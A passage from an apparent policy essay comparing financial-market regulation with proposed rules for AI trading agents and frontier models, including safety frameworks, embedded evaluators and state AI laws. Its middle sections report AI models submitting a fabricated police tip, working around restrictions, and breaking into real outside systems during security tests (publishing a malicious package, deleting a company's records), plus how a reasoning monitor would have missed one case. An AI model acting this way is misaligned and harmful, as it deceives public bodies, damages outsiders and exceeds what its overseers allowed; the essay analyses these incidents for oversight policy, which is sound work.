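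FINRA similarly reminded its members in 2024 that its rules are intended to be technology neutral and apply to generative AI. In a report on its priorities for 2026, it warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and take so many steps that nobody could trace how they reached a result. The advice concerns agents a firm uses in its own business. A broker has much less control over a customer's own agent and can hardly test a model it does not run.

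In Britain, the FCA announced in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and on rules that make senior managers personally accountable. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this wait-and-see approach in January 2026 and asked for practical guidance by the end of the year, along with stress tests designed for AI. In February, ESMA went further than the FCA by explaining how the EU's algorithmic trading rules apply to AI, but the duties in those rules fall on investment firms, so they do not cover people trading their own savings.

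The most detailed questions came from seven House Democrats, led by Bill Foster, who wrote to Atkins on 23 June 2026 (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026). They noted that brokerages were disclaiming any duty to supervise, monitor or audit the agents they admitted. They asked 13 questions, including whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations, when an agent's developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether Congress needs to pass a new law. They also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its withdrawn proposal on predictive data analytics. They requested answers by 31 July, but the SEC does not appear to have published any.

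The Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or with the rules of the SEC and bodies such as FINRA. Robinhood therefore cannot escape the market access rule or its duty of best execution by telling customers that they "assume all risk" for agents' trades. But if Robinhood has broken no rule, that language may well decide who bears an ordinary loss, such as when an agent buys stock in the wrong company because the names are similar.

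Whether an agent gives advice is a harder question. According to Roberts, Robinhood says that hosting agents is not financial advice and that following one is like asking the internet or a friend. The comparison is reasonable for an agent that the customer chose and connected. It is weaker for the built-in agent, since Robinhood selects the models, supplies the tools and data, and earns money when customers trade. If the SEC decided that such an agent makes recommendations, Regulation Best Interest would apply without any new rule. Otherwise, the agent would fall into the same regulatory gap as the prompts that the withdrawn proposal was meant to cover.

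Developers could cite *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) in their defence, in which the Supreme Court held that the publisher of a general investment newsletter did not have to register as an adviser. The newsletter gave every reader the same opinions. An agent that studies one customer's holdings and trades for that customer looks much more like an adviser, although the developer could reply that it sells a general tool and that the customer decides how to use it.

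### The CFTC's forum

So far, the CFTC has only held public discussions on AI agents that trade. Its Innovation Task Force, set up in March 2026, announced a series of public roundtables called the Frontier Forum (CFTC, 2026) and held the first on 28 October. One session covered advanced AI in derivatives markets, and the other covered agents that carry out transactions for people. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026), the panelists came mostly from technology, trading and crypto companies and industry groups, and the agenda announced no regulatory decision.

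CFTC Chair Selig gave the example of a refrigerator that earns rewards by staking Ether (locking up the cryptocurrency to help run its network) and spends them on groceries. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he asked whether the developer of such an agent should register, who is responsible for what it does, and how a regulator would find the customer behind its trades. He said the current framework assumes that regulators can identify each participant and its role.

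Existing rules can reach an agent that trades on a registered broker's platform. The broker knows its customer, and under the principles that replaced Regulation AT, a futures exchange has to check every electronic order, including an agent's. Selig's difficulty arises mainly when an agent holds crypto assets itself and trades without a broker, because rules that place controls at a registered firm then have no firm to apply to.

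He also saw benefits, such as giving small traders and businesses the kind of risk management that institutions have, and acknowledged that agents built on similar models might make correlated trades. He described his plans as "grounded" and asked the industry for suggestions, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. As of early December 2026, the CFTC does not appear to have followed the forum with a proposed rule. It is also building AI tools to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

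### A label for agents' orders

Judging by the six earlier cases, trading agents meet only some of the conditions that led to a special rule. Regulators can already apply the broker's duties to each order, but nobody can check how many accounts are following the same model. A modest special rule could address this by requiring brokers to mark agents' orders and name the model. Germany has required exchange members to identify their algorithms in this way since 2013. A broker that gives agents separate accounts already knows which orders are theirs, so labelling them would cost little.

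A requirement to label orders from AI agents would also be easy to avoid. Some AI models can operate an ordinary website by moving the cursor and clicking. If a customer gave such a model the password to a normal account, the broker could not readily tell its orders from the customer's own. If labelled orders faced tighter limits or delays, the customers who most wanted to escape them would have a reason to switch to this method, and the broker would lose the separate account and approval setting along with the label.

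## Whether frontier AI models meet the conditions

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, meet most of the conditions that made special rules necessary in financial markets, but fewer of the conditions that made those rules workable. AI trading agents send most of their orders through brokers and exchanges that regulators already supervise, but frontier models also write software, search the web and fill in forms for customers who have no regulator in common.

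| Condition | Do frontier models meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm faster than a person can step in | Partly | The known incidents took hours, but staff could not watch every test |
| Losses that fall on others | Yes | Outside companies lost data, though the known losses seem small |
| A duty that firms cannot carry out or regulators cannot check | Yes | A developer found incidents months late, and regulators had little right to inspect its records |
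| Voluntary measures tried and found uneven | Partly | Outside evaluators have only just started, on terms that differ by company |
| A control known to work | Partly | Cutting off the internet works for tests but not for most ordinary use |
| A registered firm through which all the activity passes | No | Anyone with enough computers can run a model whose developer publishes it |
| A definition that people can apply | Partly | Computing power is easy to count but is a loose guide to ability |
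| A public incident | Yes | There were several in 2026 |

Much of the evidence about harm comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, because it has published long accounts of its own failures. Its models do not necessarily behave worse than others. OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour.

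### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out as a test. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form offering information. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model said it remembered seeing someone "matching the description", although the site contained no description of a perpetrator. The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

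Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in to sites, open accounts, give out personal details, buy things or send anything destructive, but it had not forbidden filling in and submitting forms, which is what went wrong. A list of trading controls drawn up in 2010 would probably have missed Knight's unused code in the same way.

Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October along with other cases. One model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. Others exploited flaws in outside servers or got around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't finish a task.

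### Four break-ins during security tests

Four earlier incidents did more damage. Anthropic traces them to "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target computer and retrieve hidden text. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, then used a password leaked by one of the affected systems to enter a security company's database |
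| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task |

Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work, so someone monitoring it would have had far longer to intervene than Knight's staff did. Events moved faster after Mythos 5 published its package. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems in that time.

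The main obstacle to human supervision was the number of runs. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a test. One person spending 15 minutes on each would need about 20 working years. The company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which would take about 67,000 working years at the same pace. Software selected 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them. Developers therefore depend on automatic monitoring as heavily as brokers do, even though a person could have stopped any one of these incidents.

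### Who could have seen the failures

The January incident, involving Opus 4.6, came to light only in August. Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, which staff found while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Similarly, the SEC was asking about something else when it learned that the exchange owner ICE had reported late.

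Technology-neutral duties applied. The law forbids breaking into other people's computers with any tool, although the main US statute punishes intentional access, and Anthropic's staff did not intend any. Victims can also sue a company whose carelessness damages their property. Anthropic could have known in advance what these duties required, but it did not see the breaches in time to act, and no US regulator seems to have had a general right to inspect its test records.

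An ordinary precaution might still have prevented the break-ins. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. The case therefore looks like Knight's missing capital limit, where the remedy was enforcement. But a rule required Knight to have that limit, and no comparable rule seems to have required Anthropic or its testing partner to check the connection.

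Anthropic also misjudged the incidents at first. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Researchers then re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Regulation SCI allows for such mistakes by requiring a quick notice, which the exchange can correct later.

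Automatic monitoring had a related weakness. Anthropic tested a program that reads a model's written reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the program to classify the environment as simulated.

### Who bore the losses

The losses in these incidents fell on outsiders, including the security company and the firm whose records Opus 4.7 deleted. Nobody appears to have published a total, and it is probably far below the $460 million Knight lost. But Knight paid for most of its own error, while the developer bore little of the direct damage in these incidents.

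The break-ins are weak evidence about everyday use, because they happened in exercises that asked the models to attack computers, without the safeguards Anthropic puts on released products. The company thinks similar behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. The police tip is harder to dismiss for these reasons, since the task was harmless.

### Company safety frameworks

Developers' main voluntary measure is a safety framework, in which a company lists dangerous abilities and promises stricter safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

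These thresholds are hard to apply. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on its third level of safeguards without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. That was cautious, but a broker can check whether an order exceeds its credit limit. Anthropic also writes the framework, judges its own compliance and can revise the text. Under the voluntary Automation Review Policy of 1989, the SEC at least wrote the requests and sent its own inspectors, and Nasdaq still fell short.

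### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators had some inside access before 2026. Four companies let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, then approved which non-public information it could disclose. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing evaluators permanently inside each frontier company, comparing them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had received "employee-like access". It also mentioned the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

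OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Their terms vary. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in detail, and the table compares these with METR's at Anthropic and with the position of a federal examiner at a large US bank.

| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
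|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Federal law | The company's agreement | The company's agreement |
| Who chooses the examiners | The regulator | The company chooses the organisation | OpenAI also approves each person |
| What they may see | All the bank's affairs | Roughly what an employee can | A handful of models, selected tests and past records |
| What the public learns | Very little, because examination reports are confidential | A report, with redactions | A report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
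| Power to order changes | Yes | No | No |

Like the bank examiner, an SEC examiner at an exchange has a legal right to see the exchange's records, and their findings normally stay confidential.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks. OpenAI decides on requests for further access, and Transluce will publish which ones OpenAI refused. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

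Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

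OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits the company with voluntarily admitting credible assessors and thinks it may well have met the White House Accord, but concludes that it has not kept Altman's promise.

METR's work at Anthropic was the first substantial test of the idea. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). SEC inspectors in the late 1990s averaged seven days at each exchange or similar body. METR reached the clear and unwelcome conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic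 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable aim if faster development is itself the risk. Leaks are also possible. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for accessing public models, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information.

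Banks have the same problem with secrets, so the law lets examiners see everything but publish almost nothing. This works because the regulator can order a bank to change. An AI evaluator's only sanction is to publish its findings, so each redaction weakens it more than it would weaken a bank examiner.

Evaluators' independence is the other weak point. Reuters found in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and it noted experts' concern that the companies choose their own reviewers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because some of METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Money is less of a concern, since METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*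 that it accepts no payment for its assessments, but it still needs the company's permission to return.

Coverage is also uneven. METR's list of past assessments marks its work on the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as "No company involvement". But the arrangements are only weeks old, so it is too early to say that they have failed in the way the SEC's voluntary programme did.

### A check as definite as a price limit

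Checking a credit limit means comparing two numbers, and everyone can agree on the result. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the nearest equivalent for a frontier model. A classifier, a program trained to recognise a type of behaviour, watches for a model that tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like a pre-trade control, it acts before anyone investigates.

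A classifier makes a judgement, however, which can be wrong. Anthropic tested several of its safeguards against the three incidents it had analysed in depth. Its new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that guard one of its released models against cyberattacks would have stopped all three incidents, and those in its programming tool would have stopped two. But three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic already knew what it was looking for.

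Isolation is more clear-cut. Before a test begins, a program inside the environment can try to reach an outside address, and the test can proceed only if the attempt fails. A rule could require this check whenever a developer tests a model without its usual safeguards. The check would take little effort, and an inspector could verify it from the logs.

The same rule would not work for most paying customers, who want the model to use the internet. It also would not have suited the test that produced the police tip, which needed real web pages, although saved copies might have worked. After that incident, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works.

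### Where the control could sit

Every order reaches a US exchange through a registered broker, but not all use of frontier models passes through such an intermediary. A few developers train the most capable models, and those that sell access through their own computers can monitor customers and cut them off. Some developers instead release open-weight models, publishing the numbers that make up the model so that others can run it on their own machines. Those users can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can neither see nor stop what they do with it.

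DeepSeek estimated that V4, its open-weight model released in April 2026, was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If that gap is typical, a control on customers' use that binds only the leading developers would cover every model with a given ability for six months at most.

The gap matters much less for harm during development. The break-ins and the police tip happened while a developer was testing its own models, and a company that plans to publish a model must train and test it first. A rule about testing could therefore apply to open-weight developers as easily as to Anthropic, at least in countries whose regulators can reach them.

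### Computing power as a definition

Lawmakers have defined frontier models mainly by the number of operations a developer uses to train them. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26.

A developer with 20,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second would reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days and 10^25 in under six. The developer can calculate this before training starts, which makes the definition far easier to apply than "covered technology" in the SEC's analytics proposal.

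But the threshold measures computing, and the amount needed for a given ability keeps changing. If better methods cut that amount to a third each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today will take about 6.7 × 10^25 next year, which is below California's threshold, and about 7.4 × 10^24 after three years, which is below the EU's too. Meanwhile, cheaper chips will push more developers over both thresholds. The first market-wide trading halts, set in index points, had a similar fault until the exchanges switched to percentages, but there is no agreed unit of ability that the AI thresholds could switch to.

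The drafters expected some of this. The European Commission can amend its threshold and designate models below it, and California's technology department must recommend updates every year.

### The special rules already made

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Broadly the same as California |
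| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical incidents | Publish safety protocols and report critical incidents |
| Usual deadline for reports | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
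| Status in early December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

All three laws apply specifically to AI but mostly let developers choose how to comply. California's law, like Regulation SCI, turns a voluntary practice into a duty, because a developer that breaks its own published framework now breaks the law. The EU's law comes closest to giving regulators a bank examiner's powers. The European Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, but the law's duties apply to models placed on the EU market, so tests of unreleased models are harder for it to oversee. New York's law puts its new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises the state's banks and insurers.

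None of the laws clearly required a prompt report of the 2026 incidents. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A false tip in a spam folder does not qualify, and the malicious package probably does not either, since Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. Under Regulation SCI, by contrast, the SEC penalised ICE for reporting a trivial intrusion late.

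The federal government has done more to oppose state AI laws than to add to them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. Transformer reported in April 2026 that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who favours a single national standard, was preparing an AI bill and that the Democrat Sam Liccardo would not co-sponsor it. Congress does not appear to have overridden the California or New York laws as of early December.

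### The case for relying on existing law

Existing law covers most of what went wrong. A company whose model deletes someone's records can face a negligence claim, and privacy law protects the users whose data it took. A bank or hospital that uses a model keeps all its legal duties. These laws also apply to small and open-weight models that no computing threshold covers.

Liability should also suit frontier developers better than trading firms. Yadav objected that a trading firm's error could cost more than the firm owned and spread in ways nobody could foresee. Companies that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for every loss documented so far, and their transcripts are better evidence for a court than Knight's logs were.

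The adopted financial rules mostly required controls that firms already used. Likewise, a special rule for frontier AI written at the start of 2026 would probably have required outside tests of finished models, the usual practice at the time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Developers might have spent the year complying with the wrong requirement.

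No law seems to have required Anthropic to search 481 million transcripts or publish what it found. If regulators fined developers for every incident, developers would have an incentive to search less.

This is a strong case against prescribing how developers should control their models, but a much weaker one against requiring them to disclose information, because people cannot sue over harm they don't know about. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for almost three months without knowing that a machine had written it, and the victims of the January break-in had to wait for Anthropic to find it. Regulation SCI addresses the worry about punishing candour by allowing brief quarterly summaries of trivial events and penalising late reports.

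A duty like that could require notice within 24 hours whenever a developer's model enters someone else's system without permission or sends false information to a public body. It would not depend on a view about which safeguards work, but it would not have revealed the January break-in any sooner, because the 24 hours would have started only when Anthropic discovered the break-in in August.
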